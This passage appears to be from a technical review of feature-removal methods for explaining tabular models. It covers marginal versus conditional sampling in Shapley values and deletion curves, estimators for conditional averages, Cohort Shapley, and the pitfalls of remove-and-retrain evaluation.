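All the models had to predict on the same kind of shuffled rows, but the impossible rows did not make the linear model less accurate. A linear model fitted to a linear process stays accurate outside the data. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance of a feature in such a model depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread, whatever its correlations with other features. The errors require both correlated features and a model flexible enough to predict badly where it has no data, but most uses of forests and neural networks on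 tables meet both conditions.

More data only partly corrected the exaggerated importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Another set of simulations lowered their weights to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of rows. With weak correlations, the exaggeration disappeared in larger samples. With strong correlations, it shrank, but the average rank of the two features stayed at 5 or above (1 being least important), while their weights imply an average rank of 4.

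A simpler simulation shows what happens inside the forest. The outcome is now $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ but no influence. On a plot of one feature against the other, the 200 training points lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low contains almost no training rows, but each tree still has to assign it to some leaf, and a leaf predicts the average outcome of its training rows. In some trees that leaf extends down from the top of the diagonal, where outcomes are high, and the prediction is about right. In others it extends across from the bottom, where outcomes are low, and the prediction is too low. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so lowering $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays high reduces the prediction, and $x_2$ appears to matter.

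The neural networks failed in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. This variation raises the error on shuffled rows and so inflates the importance of the shuffled feature.

The simulations show that permutation importance can misrepresent how the outcome depends on the features, but not that it misrepresents the forest. In the empty corner, the forest's output changes with $x_2$ because some of its trees split on $x_2$. Someone who wants to explain this forest, rather than the process that generated its data, could reply that the importance of $x_2$ is genuine.

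### Replacement as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the principled case for this reply. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that a model receives. An applicant's real income is related to her job and debts, but the income field on the bank's computer is a number that anyone with access to the model can change without changing the other fields. The only causal fact the argument relies on is that the input fields cause the model's output, which is true whatever causes what in the applicant's life.

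The next step uses the difference between observing a value and setting it. Seeing a low income on an application tells us something about the applicant's likely debts. Typing a low income into the field tells us nothing about them. To measure what the kept inputs $S$ contribute, one should therefore set them to $x_S$ and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. In the notation of the causality researcher Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a variable instead of observing it,

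$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is marginal sampling. Janzing and colleagues argue that what Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation to the conditional average was the correct quantity all along, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP with conditional sampling make it worse.

Their main example is a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, applied to two yes-or-no features that are always equal and take each value half the time. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional Shapley values split this equally, giving 0.25 to each feature. Conditional sampling therefore violates a standard requirement for attributions, that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Marginal sampling gives $x_2$ zero.

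Another argument for marginal sampling is that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar rows is part of the model, and such rows may later occur in use. Suppose the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 on a day when the first reads 2. The row (2, 0) now occurs, and the model with the two-sided extra term returns 12. A deletion curve that jumped from 2 to 12 would have warned the operator, which no test on past data could do. Similarly, a bank that starts lending in a new country may get applicants whose combinations of income and debt were absent from its training data.

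This makes the hybrid rows relevant, but it doesn't make a deletion curve a good way to study them. Frye and colleagues object that splicing rows together is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs, since it takes the model outside its domain of validity in no particular direction. The splices come from whichever rows the tester drew, and a change in the bank's customers would probably produce different combinations. A tester who is worried about a particular fault, such as a broken thermometer, should test the model on rows with that fault.

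A causal approach does not require accepting every combination of values. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), which also explains systems by intervening on them, assumes that only interventions with positive joint probability in the observed data are possible. Applying the same condition to whole rows would exclude the pregnant men and the impossible electrons.

### Two standards of error

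Each side of the dispute reports that the other's explanations are wrong, even for linear models. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. In experiments on linear models, Janzing and colleagues found that conditional sampling gave the larger errors.

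The two papers measure error against different answers. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and take the conditional Shapley value as the quantity to estimate. Janzing and colleagues take a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with this benchmark on simulated data with three and ten features, and on columns from the HAR motion-sensor dataset. For a linear model, however, the marginal Shapley value is

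$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the average, which is exactly their benchmark. Marginal sampling was bound to win. The experiments show how far conditional values can depart from the benchmark, but they can't show that the benchmark is the right one.

Frye and colleagues used a task whose correct explanation doesn't come from either formula. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features, each row with a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model to detect outliers, and it made no errors. A row is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five received the largest Shapley values.

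With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling produced far fewer wrong explanations. Marginal sampling does worse because it can copy values from a row with a hidden value of 1 into a row with a hidden value of 0. This creates a mixture, the kind of outlier the detector is meant to find, so the explanation also has to account for outliers that the replacement introduced.

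This task is among the least favourable to marginal sampling, because the output measures whether the features fit together. But such tasks exist in practice. A fraud model that flags inconsistent applications would respond in the same way, and an investigator who asked why one application was flagged could end up checking the wrong fields.

So each rule gives a bad result in some case. Hama and colleagues take this problem from a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues and call it a catch-22, because difficulties arise whether or not one allows a variable that the model doesn't use to count as important. Kumar and colleagues saw this as a reason to doubt Shapley-based explanations in general.

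### One model under both rules

A small example shows how the dispute affects a deletion curve. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $0.9\,x_2$.

For the row (2, 2), deleting $x_1$ first gives 2, 0, 0 under marginal sampling, because the average of $x_1$ is 0 regardless of $x_2$. Under conditional sampling it gives 2, 1.8, 0, because the average of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 2 is 1.8. Deleting $x_2$ first gives 2, 2, 0 under both rules. The same outputs determine the Shapley values. Under conditional sampling, $x_1$ adds 2 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1.1. The model does not use $x_2$, but adding it first contributes 1.8 and adding it second contributes 0, so its Shapley value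 is 0.9.

The table includes a second row, (2, 2.4), which is also quite ordinary in these data.

| Row | Sampling | $x_1$ deleted first | Area | $x_2$ deleted first | Area | Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Marginal | 2, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | Conditional | 2, 1.8, 0 | 1.40 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| (2, 2.4) | Marginal | 2, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 2 and 0 |
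| (2, 2.4) | Conditional | 2, 2.16, 0 | 1.58 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 0.92 and 1.08 |

For the row (2, 2), both rules favour putting $x_1$ first, but the difference in area shrinks from 1.00 to 0.10 under conditional sampling. The conditional difference for this row is 1 minus the correlation, so it approaches 0 as the features become interchangeable. With a correlation of 0.99, the difference is 0.01, and a tester who drew only a modest number of conditional samples could easily miss it.

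For the row (2, 2.4), conditional and marginal sampling disagree about the order of the features. Conditional sampling gives $x_2$ the larger Shapley value and also favors deleting it first, although the model never reads it. A ranking by conditional Shapley values would therefore pass a deletion test that used conditional sampling, but the same ranking would get the worst possible area if the test used marginal sampling.

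Both calculations are correct. Marginal sampling shows what the model would return if these fields held other values and the remaining fields stayed as they are, and $x_2$ makes no difference to that. Conditional sampling shows what output someone should expect if they know only the values that were kept. A person who knows that $x_2$ is 2.4 expects an output of 2.16, so $x_2$ is informative about the output even though it has no influence on it.

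The example also shows that an impossible row can be harmless. If $x_2$ is 2, a value of 0 for $x_1$ is about four standard deviations from its expected value. Marginal sampling produces such rows all the time here, and the results are still right, because a model that returns $x_1$ behaves the same way everywhere. The damage in the thermometer example came from the extra term. Conditional sampling would avoid that damage by replacing $x_2$ with a value close to 2, which would leave the output at 2 and never trigger the term. The operator would therefore never learn from it that the term exists.

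Borgonovo and colleagues firmly side with the critics, but their theorem points to the same division. It concerns permutation importance measured by squared error, for a model that predicts perfectly. Unrestricted shuffling then gives twice an index that is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on the feature. Drawing the feature conditionally on all the others gives twice the variance in the outcome that remains when the others are known. For the model that returns $x_1$, the first index is 1 and the second is 0.19, because $x_2$ reveals most of $x_1$. Both indices are zero for $x_2$. Conditional sampling assigns importance to an unused feature only when a related feature that the model uses is also missing. This can happen in a Shapley value or midway through a deletion curve, but not when one removes a single feature.

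### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application. Marginal sampling produces explanations that are true to the model, because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional sampling produces explanations that are true to the data, because they spread credit over all the features that carry the relevant information.

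Their example of the first kind is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal or conditional Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. This is a deletion curve with mean replacement, although they don't call it one. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

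The result is a fair illustration, but like the experiments of Janzing and colleagues, it is not a real contest between methods. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount the log-odds change when the feature is set to its average. The ranking and the test therefore measure the same thing. Because the model is linear, the hybrid rows also could not distort the result, so the experiment does not show how a forest or a neural network would perform.

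For the second kind, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. A biologist doesn't care which gene the lasso kept. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because they also credited related genes that the model had dropped. Chen and colleagues got similar results with marginal Shapley values by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among similar features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional Shapley values took six hours.

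Frye and colleagues tested more directly whether conditional sampling measures information in the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the columns. Shapley values calculated from the accuracy of the retrained forests agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

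An auditor may want a method that gives importance to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data from 25,535 people, without including body mass index as a feature. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance because it is related to waist circumference and other features in the model. If a bank's model omitted race, the same calculation could show that the model depends on race through other columns. Marginal sampling would give race zero importance, correctly reflecting that the model doesn't use it directly, but this wouldn't help the auditor detect the indirect dependence.

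Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) still use this distinction in *ExplainerPFN*, which estimates attributions without running the model. Because different models can make the same predictions but have different Shapley values, Fonseca and Stoyanovich aim to be true to the data, which they call the only coherent target for someone without access to the model. Drawing a deletion curve requires running the model, so a tester can always choose to be true to the model instead.

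Most people who draw deletion curves want to check an explanation of a particular model. Marginal sampling suits that purpose, and impossible rows don't invalidate the curve as a description of the function the model computes. But a steep fall is usually taken to mean that the model relied on those features to make this prediction for a real person, and that conclusion holds only if the model behaves on hybrid rows much as it does on real ones. Neither rule predicts what would happen if an applicant earned more, because a higher income might also change her debts. Janzing and colleagues expressly leave such real-world effects out of their argument.

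A tester can partly check the assumption about hybrid rows by comparing the model's outputs on hybrid and real rows. Frye and colleagues did this for their outlier detector and found that the two distributions were very different. A tester can also train several copies of the model from different random starting points and run them on the same hybrids. If the copies agree on real rows but disagree on the hybrids, the data did not determine the outputs that make up the curve. Agreement on the hybrids is less conclusive, because the copies can share a bias. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, even the average of 100 forests depended on $x_2$ away from the data.

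## Can removed features be given plausible values?

The electron in the earlier example has $p_x = 3$, $p_y = 4$ and $p_t = 5$ GeV. To remove $p_x$ without creating an impossible row, a tester must replace it with 3 or −3, the only values that fit the other two. Most tables don't come with such rules written down. Conditional sampling doesn't suit every purpose, but a tester who chooses it usually has to estimate the rules from the data.

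### Gaussian and copula sampling

The simplest approach assumes that the table follows a multivariate normal distribution, in which every column is bell-shaped and all relationships between columns are linear. Aas and colleagues tried this first when they extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features. The tester computes the column means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data. Given the kept values $x_S$, the removed features then have a normal distribution with mean and covariance

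$$\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S-\mu_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S},$$

where $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ holds the coefficients of linear regressions that predict the removed features from the kept ones. The subscripts mark blocks of the covariance matrix, so $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ holds the covariances between removed and kept features. The tester draws the replacement values from this distribution. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, keeping $x_2 = 2$ gives $x_1$ a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. About 95% of the draws fall between 0.9 and 2.7, compared with −2 and 2 under marginal sampling.

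Incomes and account balances are rarely bell-shaped. A Gaussian copula keeps each column's own distribution and takes only the pattern of dependence from the normal distribution:

1. Convert each value to its percentile within its column, and that percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
2. Draw the removed features with the formulas above.
3. Convert each draw back, so that a draw at the 90th percentile of the normal becomes the 90th percentile of the column.

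The last step returns values that occur in the data, so the number of missed payments is always whole. The plain Gaussian method can draw 1.37 missed payments or a negative debt.

Neither method helps with the electron. If electrons fly left as often as right and up as often as down, $p_x$ has zero correlation with both $p_y$ and $p_t$, even though $p_y$ and $p_t$ together determine the size of $p_x$ exactly. The formulas therefore make no use of the kept values, and the draws of $p_x$ are as impossible as those from marginal sampling.

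### Copying values from similar rows

Instead of assuming a shape for the distribution, the tester can find training rows that resemble the explained row in the kept columns and copy the removed values from them. Aas and colleagues measure the distance to each training row $x^{(i)}$ with

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x_S^{(i)})^\top\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x_S^{(i)})}{|S|}},$$

which allows for the columns' different scales and for the correlations between them. They give the row a weight of $\exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$ and keep the heaviest rows until these account for, say, 90% of the total weight. The removed values of each such row go into the explained row, and the estimate is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

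These rows are still hybrids, but the mismatch is small if the donor is close. A donor electron with $p_y = 4.1$ and $p_t = 5.1$ has a $p_x$ of about 3.03 or −3.03. Combined with the original $p_y = 4$, either value implies a transverse momentum of about 5.02, compared with the original $p_t = 5$.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A small $\sigma$ relies on a few close rows and gives noisy estimates, while a large $\sigma$ includes distant rows and gives biased ones. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the method approaches marginal sampling. For the model that returns $x_1$ and the row (2, 2.4), exact conditional sampling favours deleting $x_2$ first. With unlimited data and no cut-off on the weights, the output after deleting $x_1$ is $2.16/(1+\sigma^2)$. Once $\sigma$ passes 0.28, this output drops below 2 and the test favours deleting $x_1$ first,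 so which ranking wins depends on the choice of $\sigma$.

In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version on census records with 12 features. They take the 100 nearest training rows by straight-line distance and weight them equally. Numerical columns are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and categories are one-hot encoded, so a mismatch in one category counts as much as a difference of 1.4 standard deviations in age. A married man can therefore be among a woman's nearest neighbours, and if "relationship" is the removed feature, his row supplies the value "Husband".

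Categorical features are harder still to handle with the Gaussian and copula methods, which require numbers with a meaningful order. Aas and colleagues suggest learning a numerical code for each category, but each sampled code must then be converted back into a real category. For similar-row sampling, they suggest distance measures designed for a mix of numerical and categorical columns.

They compared their samplers on simulated data, where they could calculate the correct conditional Shapley values. In a test with ten skewed, correlated features and a boosted-tree model, ordinary Kernel SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182. The error was 0.526 with the copula, 0.377 with the Gaussian method and 0.307 with similar rows. TreeSHAP, which uses path weighting, had an error of 1.181, so it was not a good substitute for conditional averaging here. In other tests, the Gaussian method was generally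 best on normally distributed features, and similar rows were best on data with two well-separated clusters.

The lowest error in the ten-feature test, 0.199, came from a combination that used similar rows when at most three features were kept and the Gaussian method otherwise. Similar rows work well only when so few features are kept, which happens only near the end of a deletion curve. With 20 features, 16 of the curve's 19 intermediate points keep more than three, so the combined method would use Gaussian sampling for most of the curve, including the early removals that best separate good rankings from bad ones.

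### Generative models

More flexible models can learn the conditional distributions without assuming a normal shape. A conditional inference tree uses the kept columns to split the training rows into groups with similar values in the removed columns, then draws values from the group that the explained row falls into. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses rows into a few numbers and rebuilds them. One variant trains on rows with random columns hidden and learns to generate the hidden values from the visible ones, so a single network works for every step of every curve. Both methods can handle categorical columns.

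Values sampled from a fitted model are only as realistic as that model. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, object to using a second black box to explain the first, and note that such sampling still produces rows nobody has observed.

### Predicting the output without generating rows

A deletion curve needs the average output at each step, not the individual rows behind it. Surrogate regression estimates that average directly. The tester runs the model on the real training rows, hides the removed columns and fits a second model, $g$, that predicts the first model's output from the kept columns. The fit minimises the squared error

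$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The target is $f(X)$, not the true outcome. To see why the best $g$ is the conditional average, fix the kept values at $x_S$ and call the prediction there $c$. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid x_S\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]-c\bigr)^2.$$

The first part doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only if $c$ equals the conditional average, which is the $F(x_S)$ needed for the curve. In the earlier default example, 15 of the 25 low-income applicants had an output of 0.9 and 10 had 0.1. Predicting 0.58 for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.154, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.256. The choice of loss matters, because minimising the absolute error would give 0.9 instead.

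The explained model never runs on a hybrid row, so two models that agree on every real row get identical deletion curves. With similar-row sampling this is only approximately true, because the donor rows don't match exactly.

The work lies in the number of fits. One applicant's curve with 20 features needs 19 regressions, and other applicants with other rankings need more, as do the random controls. The alternative is to train one regression for all sets of features, by making masked copies of the rows and adding columns that mark what is missing. (Some papers reserve the word "surrogate" for this single model.)

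### Conditional averages from a pretrained model

TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, removes the need to train each regression. Given rows with known answers as context, it predicts the answers for new rows in one pass. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) applied it once for each set of features, with the kept columns as inputs and the explained model's outputs as answers. TabPFN served only as the estimator, and the explained models were of other kinds.

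The first simulation used eight normally distributed features, with 1,000 rows for training and 250 to explain. The Gaussian and related samplers were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the data met their assumptions. They were notably less accurate when the data were skewed. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, which included linear models, random forests and boosted trees.

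Nobody knows the correct conditional averages for real datasets, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between each estimate and the model's actual prediction and averaged it over feature sets and test rows. The table shows some of their results. One version of the abalone data includes a categorical column.

| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Adult, 14 features |
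|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN, one fit per set | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

These figures include the variance term from the formula above, so even a perfect estimator would score above zero, and only the differences between methods measure estimation error. TabPFN did best on the first three tables, though by small margins over the autoencoder. On Wine, it scored 0.129, which is about 80% higher than a random forest's 0.071 and much closer to marginal sampling, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse than tree-based regression. The explained model for Wine was itself a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and they recommend choosing an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

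TabPFN took about four minutes on the larger abalone table, while the autoencoder took almost 12 hours. On the Adult dataset, TabPFN took three days and a tree-based alternative took 35 days. TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on CPUs, so some unknown part of the speedup came from the hardware.

The shortcuts that take less computation worked less well. Giving TabPFN complete rows as context and blanking the removed features only at prediction time raised the error on the smaller abalone table from 1.136 to 5.074. Including masked rows in the context helped, but TabPFN accepts at most 50,000 context rows, which leaves about three for each set of features on Adult.

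The average error in this study gives little weight to the cases that matter most for deletion curves. Adult has 16,382 sets that keep some but not all of its 14 features, and only 105 of them keep 12 or 13, as the first two removals do. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the curve is accurate over those two steps, where a good ranking should make it steep.

### Nearby reference rows and cohorts

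A tester can also make the altered rows less implausible without estimating a distribution, by choosing a reference row close to the explained one, as Hama and colleagues did with their matched rows. If the reference electron has momenta of 3.3, 4.4 and 5.5 GeV, replacing $p_x$ gives a row whose components imply a transverse momentum of 5.19 GeV, while the recorded value is 5 GeV. The row is still impossible, but the implied value is much closer than the 12.6 GeV in the earlier example.

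Choosing a reference row close to the explained row doesn't prevent logically impossible combinations. If the explained row is a man and the reference row is a pregnant woman who matches him in every other respect, replacing the pregnancy value before the sex value produces a pregnant man. Using a nearby row also narrows the question, because the curve then explains only why the prediction differs from that of a similar case.

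Mase and colleagues avoid hybrids entirely with a method called Cohort Shapley. For each column, the user decides which values count as similar to the explained row's, such as the same category or the same range of incomes. The cohort $C(S)$ consists of the real rows that are similar in every kept column, and the partial prediction is the cohort's average output:

$$F(x_S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)} f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr).$$

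Removing a feature drops one condition, so the cohort grows until it contains the whole table.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no columns. The combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible, and the other seven are equally common. The model outputs 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for everything else. Changing (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) one column at a time, from left to right, passes through the impossible row and gives a curve of 0, 0, 1, 0. The cohort curve is 0 throughout. Like other conditional methods, the cohort method can give credit to features the model doesn't use. For the model $x_1 - 2x_2$ on the same table, the third column has a Shapley value of 0.03.

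The method needs the model's predictions but not the model, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. But a cohort curve describes a table of predictions rather than a function, so it changes if the bank's customers change, even if the model stays the same. The curve also may not start at the prediction being explained, because a cohort that matches on every column can include other people with different outputs.

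How the user defines similarity also matters. Mase and colleagues consider ranges more transparent than a fitted sampler, and cite statistical work that found little benefit beyond five to ten ranges per column. Their COMPAS data have 5,278 defendants and five columns with 120 possible combinations of values, an average of 44 defendants per combination. Ten columns with five ranges each would have almost ten million combinations.

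### When too few rows match

Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and 20 unrelated yes-or-no columns, each split evenly. About 1,250 rows match the explained row on any three columns, but only about ten match on any ten. After the first removal, 19 columns remain, and the expected number of rows that match on all of them is 0.02. Related columns increase the number of matches, but matches are still scarcest at the start of the curve.

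When few rows match the remaining features, the effect on the curve depends on the method. A cohort always includes the row being explained, so if no other row matches, the cohort's average is the original prediction. The curve then stays flat for the first several removals, even if they include the most important feature. Similar-row sampling uses less similar rows as donors and becomes more like marginal sampling. The Gaussian method always gives a result, but that result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

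Surrogate regression tends to err in the other direction. Suppose the model predicts 0.80 and ignores years in the job. Removing that feature should leave the output at 0.80, and any sampler does this exactly, because the model still receives the original values of every feature it uses. A regression has to learn to reproduce the model's predictions. If it smooths high predictions towards the average, it might return 0.74, and the curve drops by 0.06 even though the model doesn't use the removed feature. A tester can detect this error by fitting the regression with all features kept and comparing its predictions with the model's.

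An error at one intermediate point changes the area under the curve by that error divided by the number of features. Random errors partly cancel, but with 20 features, a consistent bias of 0.06 at all 19 intermediate points shifts the area by 0.057. Different rankings are tested on different sets of features, so the bias can differ between them and change which ranking scores best.

### Checking whether the rows are plausible

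Some implausible hybrids can be detected because they break known rules. Mase and colleagues mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic, and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. A program can count how many hybrids break such rules at each step, but only if someone has listed the rules.

A more general check is to train a classifier to tell hybrid rows from real ones. The tester mixes equal numbers of each, trains on part of the mixture and measures accuracy on the rest, keeping each real row in the same part as the hybrids made from it. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, and a much higher one means it can recognise rows made by the replacement rule. It is best to repeat this at several points along the curve, since the first and last rows are real by construction and any unrealistic rows lie between them.

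The classifier can be highly accurate even when the curve is sound. For example, it may be separating the rows by values that only hybrids contain, such as 1.37 missed payments, which the explained model might handle well. The curve can also be wrong when accuracy is low. If 2% of the hybrids are impossible and the rest look real, even an ideal classifier is right only 51% of the time, yet those 2% may produce the most extreme outputs. The tester should therefore look at the model's outputs on the rows that the classifier is most confident are hybrids. Mase and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to tell exactly where the real data end, so any cut-off for discarding rows is a judgement.

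A replacement rule can also pass the test by removing nothing. If the explained row is among the training rows, its nearest neighbour in the kept columns is itself, and the sampler may copy the original values back. The resulting rows are perfectly realistic and the curve is flat. Copying violates the requirement of Covert and colleagues that removed values have no influence, yet the error measure in the TabPFN study would be zero, the best possible score. Keeping the explained rows out of the sampler's training data prevents this.

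## Can retraining, or a model that accepts missing inputs, solve the problem?

Conditional sampling makes the altered rows resemble the training data. A tester can instead train a model on rows with removed features, so that it learns to handle them. But a deletion curve is supposed to test an explanation of one particular model, and most remedies of this kind change the model.

### Remove and retrain

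Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), for image classifiers. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation simulations.) The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model as usual, then compute attributions for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. In each input, overwrite the top-ranked 10% of features with an uninformative value, such as the mean.
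3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training set, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat the training several times and average the results, because two training runs never give quite the same model.
6. Do the same for larger fractions, plot accuracy against the fraction removed, and compare the curve with that of a random ranking.

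Retraining separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs, which an ordinary deletion curve combines. The new model has seen the replacement value thousands of times and has learned that it carries no information, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to the value being unfamiliar. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, overwriting a random 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%.

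ROAR requires many training runs. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three datasets at five levels of removal, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked features. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. Tabular models train much faster, but ROAR also requires attributions for the training rows. For the CERN collisions, exact Shapley values take 131 million model runs for the 2,000 explained rows and would take 5.2 billion for the 79,931 training rows.

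### A new model at every step

Every point on a ROAR curve after the first comes from a model that nobody has deployed and that the attributions don't describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the features were of no use to the model or other features carry the same information.

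On a table with related columns, the second case is common. One example is the earlier model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome is now $x_1$ itself. Overwriting $x_1$ with its mean raises the original model's mean squared error from 0 to 1. A retrained model predicts $0.9\,x_2$ instead and has an error of only 0.19. At a correlation of 0.99, the error would be 0.02. Removing $x_1$ would hardly change the ROAR curve, even though the original model depends entirely on $x_1$.

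Hooker and colleagues demonstrated their method, ROAR, on an artificial table with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label. They removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features had gone. They concluded that ROAR is far better at exposing a bad ranking.

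That is right about the data but doubtful as a statement about the model. Each row is

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the sign of $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is noise shared by all 16 features, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for the last 12. If each feature has its own draw of $\epsilon$, the weights of the best linear model are proportional to

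$$\mathbf{a} - c\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + 0.01}.$$

The last 12 features therefore get weights proportional to $-c\,d_j$, which are generally nonzero. The model uses these features to subtract the shared noise from the four informative features, and overwriting them ruins the subtraction. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four features that remain. The fast fall without retraining correctly indicated that the original model relied on the 12.

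A retrained model can also use features that the original neglected. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an outcome equal to $x_1$. Suppose a badly trained model relies on $x_2$. A correct attribution ranks $x_2$ first, but removing $x_2$ does not lower a retrained model's accuracy, because $x_1$ still determines the outcome. A fixed ranking that always puts $x_1$ first, regardless of the model, gets the best possible ROAR score, because a model retrained without $x_1$ predicts no better than chance.

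Their image experiments suggest this also happens in practice. Blurring the attributions cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the erased regions. On one dataset of bird photographs, with half of each image erased, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on the model. In a table, a ranking that happens to put salary, income and tax paid next to each other would have a similar advantage over one that spreads them out, even though columns can't be blurred.

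A different flaw can make a good ranking look bad. ROAR removes different features from different rows, and the retrained model may be able to detect which ones are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions the positions of missing pixels as an extra cue, and Madsen and colleagues object that the method leaks the correct label. Suppose missed payments rank first for applicants who the bank's model predicts will default, and income ranks first for everyone else. Once the top feature in each row has been replaced with its column mean, the retrained model can recognise the means. If the mean appears under missed payments, the first model classed that applicant as a defaulter. The retrained model can copy that classification, so its accuracy stays high even though the most useful value in every row has gone.

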